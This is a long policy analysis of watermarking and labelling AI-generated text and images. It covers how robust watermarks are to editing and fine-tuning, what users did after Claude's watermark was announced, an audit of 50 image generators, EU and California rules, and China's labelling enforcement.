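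The public version of SynthID-Text barely worked on computer code. Nemecek and colleagues measured how well the detector ranked marked samples above unmarked ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.55 and 0.57 on code, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 on prose. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart.

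### What editing does to the mark

Editing weakens the watermark. According to 樊, the detection rate for 400-token texts in OpenAI's tests fell from 92% before editing to 66% when testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

The simplified detector helps explain why replacing a quarter of the words removes much more than a quarter of the signal. Suppose each word's score depends on the word itself and the four before it. When someone replaces one word, the detector also recalculates the scores of the next four from the altered text. A word keeps its original score only if it and the four before it are unchanged. When 25% of the words change at random, that happens about 24% of the time (0.75 to the fifth power), so the surplus of ones falls from 12 percentage points to less than three.

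| Share of words replaced | Simplified detector, 400 words | OpenAI's test of textGrain, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 92% |
| 10% | 69% | 66% |
| 25% | 11% | 17% |

If each replacement affected only its own score, the simplified detector would still find about 90% of the texts with a quarter of their words replaced. The close agreement in the table is partly coincidence, since textGrain scores words differently and using four preceding words is an assumption. But each word's score does depend on the words before it, which makes scattered changes especially damaging. Cutting a long passage in half does less harm, because most of the remaining words still follow the same words as before.

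Anthropic has said that light editing probably won't completely remove Claude's watermark, but that a complete rewrite will. Judging by OpenAI's figures, a mark can become nearly useless well before a complete rewrite, though Claude's method is different and may hold up better or worse. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier research in which paraphrasing with a second AI model greatly weakened this type of mark and translation removed it.

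textGrain may be more fragile than some older methods. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee compared it mathematically with Gumbel-max, a watermark in which the key settles each word completely. They considered texts of n words in which the share of words that still carry the mark shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵖ, and the probability that the model leaves for anything except its favourite word shrinks in proportion to 1/n^q. A higher p means heavier editing, and a higher q means more predictable text. As the texts get longer, the best possible detector finds Gumbel-max if 2p + q is below 1, but finds the basic form of textGrain only if 2p + 2q is below 1.

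For example, if p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, the first sum is 0.8 and the second is 1.2, so Gumbel-max is detectable and textGrain isn't. In a 10,000-word text, those values would correspond to about 16% of the words keeping the mark and the model giving its most likely word a probability of about 97%. The theorem concerns texts that grow without limit, so it can't give a detection rate for a school essay. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a simple watermark that restricts the model no more than textGrain does and stays detectable in cases where textGrain doesn't. The weakness therefore comes from how OpenAI built textGrain and isn't an unavoidable result of preserving variety.

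Editing also makes a positive result less reliable. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens, of which ChatGPT wrote 200, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the other 800. If the students don't edit the ChatGPT essays, the detector catches 184 of them and flags eight innocent students, so about 96% of its positive results are correct. If all 200 students replace a quarter of the words, it catches 34 and still flags eight innocent students, so 81% are correct. Even when a positive result is correct, Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

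### What Claude's users objected to

Thousands of people joined the online arguments about Claude's watermark in August, according to Nemecek and colleagues. The most prominent complaint was that the watermark would damage code. Users can't turn it off to compare results, so nobody outside Anthropic could test this on Claude. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on the two open-weight models instead.

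They generated answers to 500 general questions and 364 programming problems, with and without the watermark. They also generated a second unmarked set with different random numbers, to see how much ordinary runs differ. The watermark changed the prose no more than changing the random numbers did. On Gemma, 61.8% of the marked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unmarked ones. On Llama the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%, a small drop but larger than chance would explain. The fear of badly damaged code therefore looks exaggerated, although both models are much smaller than Claude and Anthropic may use different settings.

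Other users feared that the watermark would identify them. Anthropic says that neither the mark nor the key contains information about the user, and the published version of SynthID-Text carries none. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could still trace text by giving each customer a separate key and checking which key matches. They found no evidence that Anthropic does this, but outsiders cannot inspect how it assigns keys, so worried users must either trust the company or stop using Claude.

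These complaints provide little evidence about people who want to pass off Claude's writing as their own, who are less likely to explain themselves in public than programmers unhappy with code quality. A student who uses Claude to write essays, for example, will probably change tools quietly.

Some users preferred to keep using Claude and remove the watermark. Tools that claimed to do this appeared within days, and one on the software-sharing site GitHub received more than 10,000 stars within a week. Stars are bookmarks, so they suggest considerable interest in removing the watermark but don't show how many people used the tool. Nobody had published evidence that it worked.

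### How many people left

On 14 August *Business Insider* reported that dozens of users had said on X that they had cancelled Claude subscriptions because of the watermark. It interviewed four of them, and some shared confirmations of their cancellations, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). One had paid for Claude Max, which costs at least $100 a month. Anthropic said it had not seen a broader trend of cancellations. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* also described many such posts, but called the people posting them "supposed" paying users.

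This shows that some people left, but gives little idea of how many. Suppose 50 people announced on X that they had cancelled. If one in 100 people who cancelled announced it, there were 5,000 cancellations, and if one in 1,000 did, there were 50,000. For a service with a million subscribers, that would be a loss of 0.5% or 5%. Both are far below 30%, though a 5% loss would still be serious.

Anthropic's statement is better evidence than the posts, because the company can see its own cancellations. But it had a motive to play them down, and it gave no numbers. The statement also came within a week of the announcement, when many customers wouldn't yet have heard about the watermark or reached the end of a billing period. On 14 August Anthropic was still describing the watermark as something future models would have, so some people may have cancelled before Claude had marked any of their text.

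Card-spending records or independent measurements of app use since August would be more convincing, but no such figures on the watermark's effect seem to be public. Counting Claude's customers would not be enough, because Anthropic has released new models since then, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and a better model can attract more customers than a watermark drives away. The analysis would have to estimate how many customers Claude would have had without the watermark.

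Cancellations also measure something different from OpenAI's survey, which asked whether people would use ChatGPT less. Someone who keeps paying for Claude to write code but takes job applications to ChatGPT uses Claude less without cancelling. Free users have no subscription to cancel, and they can switch most easily. The survey's 30% could also include people who would use ChatGPT only slightly less.

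Business customers could matter more than individuals. If the maker of a popular writing app switches from Claude's API to OpenAI's, all of the app's users move to unmarked text at once, perhaps without knowing it, and the switch wouldn't prompt many angry posts. Developers who sell their products in the EU have less to gain from switching, because they may have to mark AI text themselves.

### Why the response may have been small

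If few people left, as the limited evidence suggests, one possible reason is that people don't always act on the preferences they state, as StubHub's customers showed. OpenAI's question drew respondents' attention to both the watermark and an unmarked rival, and they could say they would switch without having to do so.

The mark is also invisible in normal use, so many customers may not know about it. In a live test, Google watermarked some of nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of the marked and unmarked ones. Customers who read the August news knew about the mark and stayed, perhaps because they concluded that a mark they couldn't see would do them no harm.

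That conclusion was reasonable while hardly anyone could check for the mark. Anthropic had promised a detection service in August but had not yet opened one. By November it was offering access to companies that need to check their own Claude output and to selected groups, including regulators, the media, fact-checkers and educational organisations. OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations may use its detector. Most people still can't test a text for Claude's mark, as Stellman (2026) observed in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

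Restricted access to the detector probably does a lot to limit switching, because a watermark can hurt users only if someone who reads their text can detect it. If so, switching should increase as more schools and employers get access. A detector can also find the mark in text written before the detector became available, so an essay submitted in October 2026 could get a student into trouble a year later. Most users probably haven't considered this.

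The difficulty of switching providers is a weaker explanation for the difference between what people said in the survey and what they did. Claude's customers may have stored projects there or built working habits around Claude Code, which would make them reluctant to cancel. But ChatGPT's users had similar ties to ChatGPT when they answered the survey. Pasting one sensitive request into another free chatbot also takes very little effort. The difficulty of switching therefore better explains why people kept their subscriptions than why they would keep using Claude for text they wanted to pass off as their own.

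Claude's users may also have seen no point in leaving because they expected other companies to add watermarks soon. Anthropic told them that other major developers had signed the same EU Code and would introduce their own marks. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in August that OpenAI might follow and that both companies were expected to apply the change worldwide. That expectation proved wrong for users outside the EU, who have known since 5 October that ChatGPT will remain unmarked for them, at least for now. If the expectation had kept them from leaving, Claude should have lost more users outside the EU after that date than before it.

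Other events make all of these explanations harder to test. People who were already unhappy with Claude's price or performance may have given the watermark as their reason for leaving, which would exaggerate its effect. New models and changes at rival companies could bring in other customers at the same time, hiding the watermark's effect.

OpenAI's decision to mark text only in the EU makes a better test possible. Researchers could compare how ChatGPT use changed after October in EU countries and in similar countries outside the EU, such as Britain and Switzerland, much as the age-check studies compared American states. If nearly a third of EU users cut back noticeably, the difference should be easy to find. A smaller change in what people use ChatGPT for would be much harder to detect. For example, students who moved only their essays to an unmarked tool would barely affect ChatGPT's total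 use.

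## Open-weight models and providers outside the rules

OpenAI can watermark ChatGPT's text in Germany and leave it unmarked in Switzerland because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control because people run the model on home computers or rented servers, where the developer can't see what it generates.

The marking step is usually separate from the model. A chatbot's watermark affects the choice of each word after the model has calculated its probabilities, and many image generators add a watermark or metadata after the picture is finished. A company that hosts the model can make sure this step always happens. People who download the model choose their own software to run it, and if that software has no marking step, the output has no mark. They may simply have picked a popular program that lacks this step, without trying to evade anything.

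Open-weight models are also good enough to replace hosted ones for many purposes. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen et al., 2026) describes the performance of open text models as close to the state of the art. Someone who left Claude or ChatGPT over a watermark might lose little in quality, although running a large model at home takes expensive hardware and some technical skill. Apps and websites built on open models remove the need for either, so it matters a great deal whether those services mark their output.

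### An audit of 50 image generators

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators before Article 50 applied. They chose the generators from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and from the most popular models and apps on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They asked each tool for at least two images, one of "a PhD student" and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They checked the images, the tools' documentation and any published code for signs of machine-readable marking.

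| Type of tool | Tools tested | Marked consistently | Marked only some images | No mark found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model in its own service, such as ChatGPT | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Service built on another company's model, such as Microsoft's Bing Image Creator | 15 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Own-brand app that doesn't say whose model it uses | 15 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
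| All tools | 50 | 14 | 5 | 31 |

The paper's figure of 38% for adequate marking includes all 19 tools that marked at least some images. This is generous, since only 14 did so consistently and six used only metadata, which is easily lost. Rijsbosch and colleagues themselves questioned whether most of the techniques were robust enough for the AI Act.

Images from open models could lack a detectable watermark even when the developer had created one. Stability AI, a British company, watermarked images in its own DreamStudio service, but the three versions of its Stable Diffusion model available to try on Hugging Face produced images with no detectable mark. So did Black Forest Labs' two Flux models there. Both companies had published watermarking code, but the tools that used their models often left it out.

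Most of the models that other tools named came from these two companies. If both companies built a durable mark into their models, app makers would no longer have to add one, and many would probably not remove it.

Some app makers charged for unlabelled images. Nine of the 50 tools put a visible AI notice or logo on their images, but three did so only in the free version and two let users switch it off. Some customers will evidently pay for an image without a visible mark. They may only dislike a logo in the corner, so this doesn't show that they would pay to avoid an invisible watermark.

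The audit probably missed some marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues could test for only two kinds of invisible watermark, because other developers hadn't released detectors. Some tools also had no download button, and saving their images another way may have removed metadata. The results are from 2025, so they show what companies did without a legal duty. In the September 2026 test of ten popular tools, 15 of 17 files carried detectable marks, which suggests marking has become common among big services. That test didn't cover the small apps that did worst in the audit.

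### Training the mark into the model

Researchers have tried to avoid relying on separate marking code by putting the watermark into the model's parameters. In the most widely used method, they take a copy of the model that watermarks its text in the ordinary way and train a second copy to imitate the first one's word probabilities. The second copy learns to favour the same words, so its text carries the watermark whatever software runs it.

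But people who download a model can change its parameters, and many do so for ordinary reasons. They often compress the model by storing each parameter less precisely, so that it fits on a smaller computer. This does little harm to the watermark, which is part of the behaviour that compression is meant to preserve. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found no visible difference in detection between models compressed to 8 bits per parameter and those compressed to 4. *OpenStamp* (2026) also reports that detection remained high after compression.

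Fine-tuning, or further training on new material, does far more damage. Scharff and colleagues trained a watermark into an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, German or French. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts.

| Text tested | Share of marked texts detected |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 98% |
| After fine-tuning, on other subjects | about 28–40% |
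| After fine-tuning, on the subject of the new training | about 15–25% |

The watermark is weakest on the subject someone adapted the model for, which is presumably what they will mostly use it for. *OpenStamp* describes a similar pattern in a model given further training in following instructions. Its watermark could remain strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions, the kind of text people usually want from a chatbot.

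Many users also merge models, combining their parameters to get the skills of each. According to Scharff and colleagues, Hugging Face has more than 40,000 merged models, and merging can unintentionally remove a watermark. Scharff and colleagues developed a training method that simulates a merge at every step and adjusts the model so that the merged version still produces marked text. With one common way of merging, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over earlier methods, and by up to 51. When they merged a German model with a mathematics model, the result carried a stronger mark than either original, so merging recovered part of what fine-tuning had removed.

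The new method made the watermark more durable without noticeably reducing text quality compared with the older way of training a watermark into a model. That comparison doesn't show how much quality either method loses relative to an unmarked model, and any such loss would put a developer's model at a disadvantage against unmarked rivals. The experiments also used fairly small text models, so they don't show how well watermarks would last in the largest models or in image generators.

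Scharff and colleagues mostly tested changes that people make to models for ordinary reasons. They report that earlier research has shown that changing a model after its release can completely remove the watermark. Someone who wants an unmarked model can also download one that never had a watermark, so even an unremovable watermark would affect only new models whose developers chose to include it.

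### What EU law requires of open-weight developers

The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but it does not exempt generative systems from Article 50. A developer's duty to mark output depends on whether it has released a system or only a model, which needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lead to the following results.

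| Who | Duty to mark output under Article 50(2) |
|---|---|
| Developer that publishes only a model's weights | None, though the Commission encourages a built-in mark |
| Developer that publishes a complete image generator under an open-source licence | Yes |
| Company that builds an app on downloaded weights and offers it in the EU | Yes, even if the weights contain no mark |
| Company that retrains someone else's AI system and offers it under its own name | Yes, as the provider of a new system |

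An app maker may rely on a watermark that the model's developer built in, but it must still show that the mark meets the legal standard. If fine-tuning has weakened the watermark, the app maker has to add another. So the duty falls on the kind of company that marked least often in the audit. Rijsbosch and colleagues criticised this arrangement because small app makers have less money and expertise than model developers, and regulators could supervise a few developers much more easily than thousands of apps.

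The rules leave a gap when no app maker is involved. Suppose someone in Lyon downloads a model's weights, runs the model at home and posts a deepfake for personal reasons. The model's developer had no duty to mark the output, and the user has no duty to disclose it because the use is personal. Even if courts treated such users as providers because they had assembled a system, a regulator would have little chance of finding them.

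The experts who drafted the Code of Practice first tried to close this gap. Their December 2025 draft suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the first draft tried to impose firm obligations on model developers that signed the Code. The final Code only encourages these developers to mark at the model level, to help the companies that build on their models.

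This change follows the wording of Article 50, which applies to systems. Maris (2026), in *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines*, also questioned whether requiring open-source models to mark their output was feasible. Maris is a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software. The results on fine-tuning support that doubt, at least for text, because a developer can't guarantee that a mark will last if users may erase it by accident.

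The Act might also reach model developers through its rules for models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced general-purpose models. Their developers must take steps to reduce that risk, and the European Commission says that marking at the model level may be one of them. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggested putting the most advanced image models in this category. That would cover a few powerful models but not the many older ones that can already make convincing fake photographs.

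### Who has not signed the Code

Several of the Code's signatories publish open weights, including Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. The European Commission's November list of signatory providers did not include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI, Hugging Face, Amazon or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Of the two companies behind most of the models named in the 2025 audit, only Black Forest Labs had signed.

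The list doesn't show whether any of the missing companies refused to sign, and some of them were already marking their images in the 2025 audit. Adobe, which is also missing, used Content Credentials in its Firefly image generator, while Midjourney and xAI used only metadata.

News reports that a company refused to sign an EU code can also mislead, because the EU has two codes for AI companies. In 2025, Meta refused to sign the code on general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security (Euronews, 2025). Meta signed the Code on marking and labelling a year later.

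The main benefit of signing is that it makes compliance easier to demonstrate. A developer that publishes only weights gains little from this because it has no marking duty under Article 50.

### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

If regulators can't supervise everyone who runs a model, they can try to supervise the businesses that distribute models, as California has chosen to do. AB 853, enacted in October 2025, applies to websites and apps that offer the source code or weights of generative AI systems for download. From 1 January 2027, they may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't put the disclosures required by California's AI transparency law into its output. On the same date, large online platforms must start checking content for provenance data, which the EU's Code only encourages them to preserve.

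A rule for hosts could affect many people because so many get open models from Hugging Face. The site also runs some models on its own servers, which visitors can try in a browser. The auditors tried five of the most downloaded image models this way, and all five produced unmarked pictures. Hugging Face could mark those pictures itself, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. Rijsbosch and colleagues think that offering this service might make the company a provider or deployer under EU law.

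Downloads are harder to control. A host breaks the Californian rule only if it acts knowingly, so it has little reason to test the models people upload and may wait for complaints instead. Courts may also have to decide whether a model meets the rule if its marking code comes as a separate file that users can leave out. The required disclosures apply only to images, video and audio, so the rule gives hosts no reason to remove an open text model that doesn't watermark its output.

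People can also download models from hosts in other countries, and AB 853 can't recall copies they already have. Under another part of California's law, a provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed it. A company with customers and a reputation would take this seriously, but someone running a downloaded model under a false name would still have the file after losing the legal right to use it.

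App stores could do more to get small apps to mark their images. Only two of the 16 phone apps in the audit did so consistently. Apple could make marking a condition of listing an image generator and check it by generating a few pictures, as the researchers did. AB 853 would probably not require this for most apps, because they send requests to a remote server and the customer never downloads a model. The same companies can also offer their tools on websites, which app stores don't control.

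Payment firms could refuse to serve companies that sell unmarked output. This would hurt apps that charge for removing labels, but it would not affect someone who runs a free model at home. Payment firms are also badly placed to judge whether a watermark meets a technical standard, and a cautious firm might drop lawful AI services. In the age-check cases, Texas had the registry lock the Motherless.com address after its owner had ignored a court. Measures like these work best against a business that needs a fixed web address or a steady income, and people can copy a model file from one another without either.

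### Who stays and who leaves

Supporters of marking rules can accept most of this and still think the rules are worthwhile. Most people use whatever tool is readily available and keep its default settings, so marking by a few large services can cover a lot of content. The age-check data showed little movement to obscure sites while familiar ones stayed open, and few Claude users seem to have cancelled over its watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues found it reassuring that the largest providers were marking images before the law required it.

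They also expected it to be extremely difficult to protect society from people with malicious intent, since much of the technology is free and smaller models make it easier to generate images at home. These people have the most to gain from an unmarked tool, but ordinary customers who find labels annoying could also switch to one. Rijsbosch and colleagues warned that visible labels on every image might drive users to providers that ignore the rules.

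Both arguments can be right, because people deceive others in different ways. A teenager who fakes a picture of a classmate may use the first app they find, while a fraud gang will choose its tools carefully. Suppose people post 100 deceptive images. In the first row of the table below, 70 come from people who use a large service that marks its images, and 30 from people who deliberately use a model that doesn't. Platforms label 60% of the marked images, about the rate in the September 2026 test. The other numbers are invented.

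| Images from marked services | Images from unmarked models | Images with a label | Share of harm labelled if all images are equally harmful | Share of harm labelled if unmarked images are ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 42 | 42% | 11% |
| 90 | 10 | 54 | 54% | 28% |

The 11% comes from counting each image from a marked service as one unit of harm and each of the others as ten. The total is 70 + 300 = 370 units, of which the labelled images account for 42. The case for covering the large services is therefore strong if most of the harm comes from careless or impulsive users, and much weaker if most of it comes from a few people who plan ahead. It also depends on whether viewers who see a label believe the image less.

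The share of AI images that each kind of tool produces is difficult to measure. The audit counted tools, so ChatGPT and a little-known phone app each count once, although ChatGPT may produce thousands of times as many images. Researchers can't work out the share by counting unmarked AI images online either, because an unmarked picture may come from an open model, a hosted service whose mark was lost, or a camera. Forensic software can help tell these apart, but it makes mistakes.

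A comparison with August 2026 would not yet be a fair test of the rules either, because the deadline for existing systems passed only on 2 December. The most direct test would be to repeat the audit on the same 50 tools in 2027 and weight each by its number of users. Researchers could also compare downloads of open image models in EU countries and elsewhere before and after the deadline. A rise in the EU alone would suggest that users were moving to unmarked tools, although many people download open models because of price or privacy.

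## China's labelling mandate

China's labelling rules have bound AI services, social media platforms, app stores and users since 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them jointly with the industry and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator. EU law, by contrast, puts few marking duties on the platforms and websites that distribute AI content, and California's rules for them start only in 2027.

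China had labelling rules before September 2025. In *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, an assessment for the Oxford China Policy Lab, Qian (2026) dates compulsory labels on some synthetic audio and video to January 2020, and on text and images to January 2023. Comparing Chinese content before and after September 2025 could therefore understate the total effect of labelling rules.

### From the AI service to the feed

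China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025, English text from AGORA) require an AI service to put a visible label on output that could confuse the public and a hidden label in every file. The confusion test excludes little, since the accompanying national standard lists chatbots, voice imitation, face swaps, and generators of images, music and video as typical cases.

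The standard is compulsory and unusually specific, as the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* shows. The label on an image must combine "AI" with "generated" or "synthesised", in characters at least 5% as tall as the image's shorter side, which would be 54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide. A video needs the label for at least two seconds at the start, so someone who joins three seconds in may miss it. An audio label can be spoken or can be a short-long-short-short rhythm, Morse code for "AI", which few listeners are likely to recognise.

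The hidden label is provenance metadata containing the provider's name or code and a unique number for the item. Providers can choose whether to protect the metadata against tampering and whether to add a watermark. The EU's Code of Practice calls for both signed metadata and a watermark. A screenshot removes metadata but can leave a watermark intact, so it is more likely to remove all hidden labelling in China's system. Labels on text are even easier to lose. A chatbot can meet the visible-label rule with a line on its screen, and metadata needs a file, so a reply pasted into an essay may carry no label of either kind.

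Platforms must check each file's metadata and tell viewers what they find.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Code it writes in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata showing that AI made the content | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No metadata, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No metadata or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

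The platform also adds its own name or code to the metadata, so the next platform can find a record even if the original file had none. Instagram, X and YouTube mostly don't add this information.

App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling documents. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Nobody may "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The Measures leave penalties to existing laws.

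### Output without a visible label

A provider may omit the visible label if a user asks. The user agreement must first make clear that labelling is then the user's responsibility, and the provider must keep logs for at least six months. The hidden label stays in the file. Qian gives the example of an artist who is willing to disclose AI use but doesn't want a large notice across the picture.

If everyone follows the rules, the audience still learns that AI made the artist's picture, because a notice appears beside it when the artist declares it or the platform reads the metadata. But someone who wants to deceive people can take a screenshot of the clean picture, which won't include the original metadata, and post it without declaring it. The logs might help the police later, if they can identify the service that made the picture and ask for its records before the provider deletes them.

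ByteDance, which owns Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), handles labelling differently in three of its products, according to Qian. Its short-video service Dramart explains the legal duties to users who choose unlabelled output. Dreamina, which generates images and video, puts a visible mark on free users' output but not on paying subscribers'. The overseas version of its video generator Seedance 2.0 isn't subject to the Chinese rules and adds no visible mark by default. People in China can reach it through a VPN.

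The exemption probably reduces switching to foreign providers, because a designer who dislikes the label can pay their current provider for files without it. The provider still keeps the metadata and the logs. Fraudsters can buy the same subscription, though the logs may deter some of them.

### What the authorities report

The CAC enforces the rules largely through campaigns that last weeks or months. The table shows its published totals for 2026.

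| Period | Target | Accounts punished | Items removed | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Unlabelled AI content | over 13,000 | 543,000 | – |
| April to early July | AI misuse, phase one | 26,000 | 6 million | 14,000 AI products and 1,300 goods |
| May to 10 July | Short videos without required labels | 21,000 | 241,000 | 1.275 million labels corrected or added |
| July to 2 September | AI misuse, phase two | 49,000 | 5.61 million | 2,400 websites and apps |

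MLex's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* describes the February action as the first major one. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) describes the action's target as false information without an AI label, which is narrower than all unlabelled content.

The largest enforcement totals are the least useful for judging the labelling rules because they include many other violations. Phase one of the AI-misuse campaign covered poor labelling, but also unregistered models, weak safety filters and poisoned training data, according to Legal Daily's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026). Phase two concentrated on false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Much of that content would have broken Chinese rules even if correctly labelled. *China Removes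 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor, reports that 98,000 accounts were removed for unlabelled content by early May. That figure matches none of the campaign totals, and the summary is itself tagged "AI generated", so the regulator's own figures are a safer guide to what it did.

The short-video campaign is more relevant. In May 2026 the CAC ordered all platforms to make people choose a label before posting a short video, and to have the tools ready by the end of that month (MLex, 2026). The six options are fiction, AI content, marketing, repost, personal opinion and "no label needed", which viewers don't see. Platforms then corrected or added 1.275 million labels, about five for every video they removed, according to figures in *短视频内容标注不规范* (Cui, 2026). This is the only figure in the table that counts labels rather than punishments.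 But the cases the CAC publicised were staged scenes, such as a supposed single father delivering takeaways with his child, so the share of labels that concerned AI is unknown.

A compulsory choice also means that creators who want to hide AI use can no longer just ignore the AI label. They must pick a different label or state that the video needs none. This may deter people who would leave out a label but not lie. It does not stop people who are willing to lie, and influencers' disclosure tools have the same weakness.

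Reporters from the state broadcaster CCTV News tried to post videos on the 12 platforms that had piloted the system since March (*六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*, 2026). Ten required them to choose a label, but the shopping site JD and Baidu's publishing platform Baijiahao let them post without one.

Companies have faced fairly mild penalties. In April the CAC announced that it had punished three platforms for labelling failures, with measures including inquiries, warnings and orders to fix the problems, and had also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Invezz's *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations* (2026) identified ByteDance as their owner.

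### What outside observers found

ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* described an abundance of unlabelled AI videos on Chinese social media in February 2026. Qian still found many on WeChat's video channels and the social network Rednote in early June, after the AI-misuse campaign had begun. Both accounts are based on browsing rather than a sample, so they show that unlabelled videos were easy to find but don't give a labelling rate to compare with the one Rijsbosch and colleagues measured.

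The official totals are also small compared with the amount of AI content produced. China produced more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua, or about 5.5 million a day. The 543,000 items removed in February equal roughly a tenth of an average day's production. This doesn't show how much the CAC missed, because people don't post many of the clips they make and label some of those they do post. But the comparison supports ChinaTalk's and Qian's view that the campaigns work mainly as warnings.

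Foreign tools account for some of the gap. Clips from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo were popular on Chinese social media, partly because Chinese models tend to avoid subversive jokes, but the clips lacked the metadata that Chinese platforms look for. Both companies mark their videos voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk, so some of the clips probably carried a mark in a format the platforms didn't read.

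Videos that mix real and AI-generated content, such as real footage of a hill under AI-generated clouds, also cause problems. Qian cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but 55% on real images that AI had partly altered.

Commercial motives also affect how strictly platforms police AI content. Rednote handled over a million cases of AI misconduct from January to April 2026, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI. Qian attributes this effort to Rednote's business, which depends on users feeling in touch with other people. Platforms that earn money from traffic may prefer to tolerate AI content. ChinaTalk adds that no platform wants to be stricter than its competitors, and that the government seems to tolerate AI clips that mock foreign rivals.

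Tools and services for removing labels are widely available despite the ban. Qian found free tools on GitHub and paid services on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. Some AI companies offered "watermark removal" features that could erase the visible labels they had put on their own images.

### AI labels on human work

Chinese platforms must label content they suspect is AI-generated, so they sometimes label human work. Writers on Rednote and Weibo have complained that platforms flagged posts they wrote themselves using popular templates. Digital artists have received so many "may contain AI" notices that some now livestream themselves drawing to prove the work is theirs. Qian reports these as common complaints but gives no error rate.

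Even an accurate detector would produce many such complaints. Rednote receives over 9 million posts a day. Suppose that 5% of them are AI-made and have lost their metadata, and that a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of human posts. It would correctly flag 360,000 posts a day and wrongly flag 85,500, so about one flag in five would be a mistake. (All these numbers except the 9 million are invented.)

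The three-part system makes such mistakes harder for viewers to interpret. If a creator openly declares a video whose metadata has gone, the platform only has to say that it may be AI-made. An artist whose hand-drawn picture triggers the detector can get almost the same wording. Viewers therefore can't easily tell whether the creator declared the use of AI or a detector guessed it, and the experiments by Gong and colleagues suggest that ambiguous labels put people off content altogether. Qian argues that wrongly flagged creators also look for ways to avoid the label, which increases demand for the tools that deceivers use.

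### Whether people changed what they watch or use

The campaign totals count what regulators and platforms did. They don't measure whether viewers noticed the labels, believed AI videos less or watched fewer of them.

AI use in China has kept growing. The country had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, shortly before the rules took effect, and Xinhua reported 602 million the following April. Production of AI audio and video clips rose 14-fold in 2025, although the rules covered only the last four months of that year. AI use did not collapse under the rules, but it may have grown more slowly than it would have without them.

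Deceptive videos still reach people. In November 2026 the police publicised ten cases of AI-made rumours from that year, including a video of a famous glass-bottomed bridge collapsing as tourists fled, according to Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026). The police said the video had caused public panic, and they took criminal measures against the man who made it. They chose these ten cases to deter others, so they don't show whether such videos have become rarer.

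### Which parts other countries could copy

Several things help China prevent evasion. It requires real-name registration online (Annie Lab, *China requires real-name registration online, but not public 'face reveals' for VTubers*, 2026), so someone who loses an account can't easily start again under a false name. The app stores run by the phone makers Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have begun rechecking apps already on sale, according to Xinhua. Using a foreign AI service often requires a VPN, which makes switching harder.

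Unlabelled videos were still easy to find, and some came from foreign tools. Countries without these controls should therefore expect less from banning accounts or vetting apps. They would also struggle to copy the mass removals, which EU law probably doesn't require just because a label is missing.

The EU may handle imported content better than China, however, because its Code of Practice commits OpenAI and Google to detection that works across providers. Videos generated with their tools reached Chinese platforms without the metadata those platforms check.

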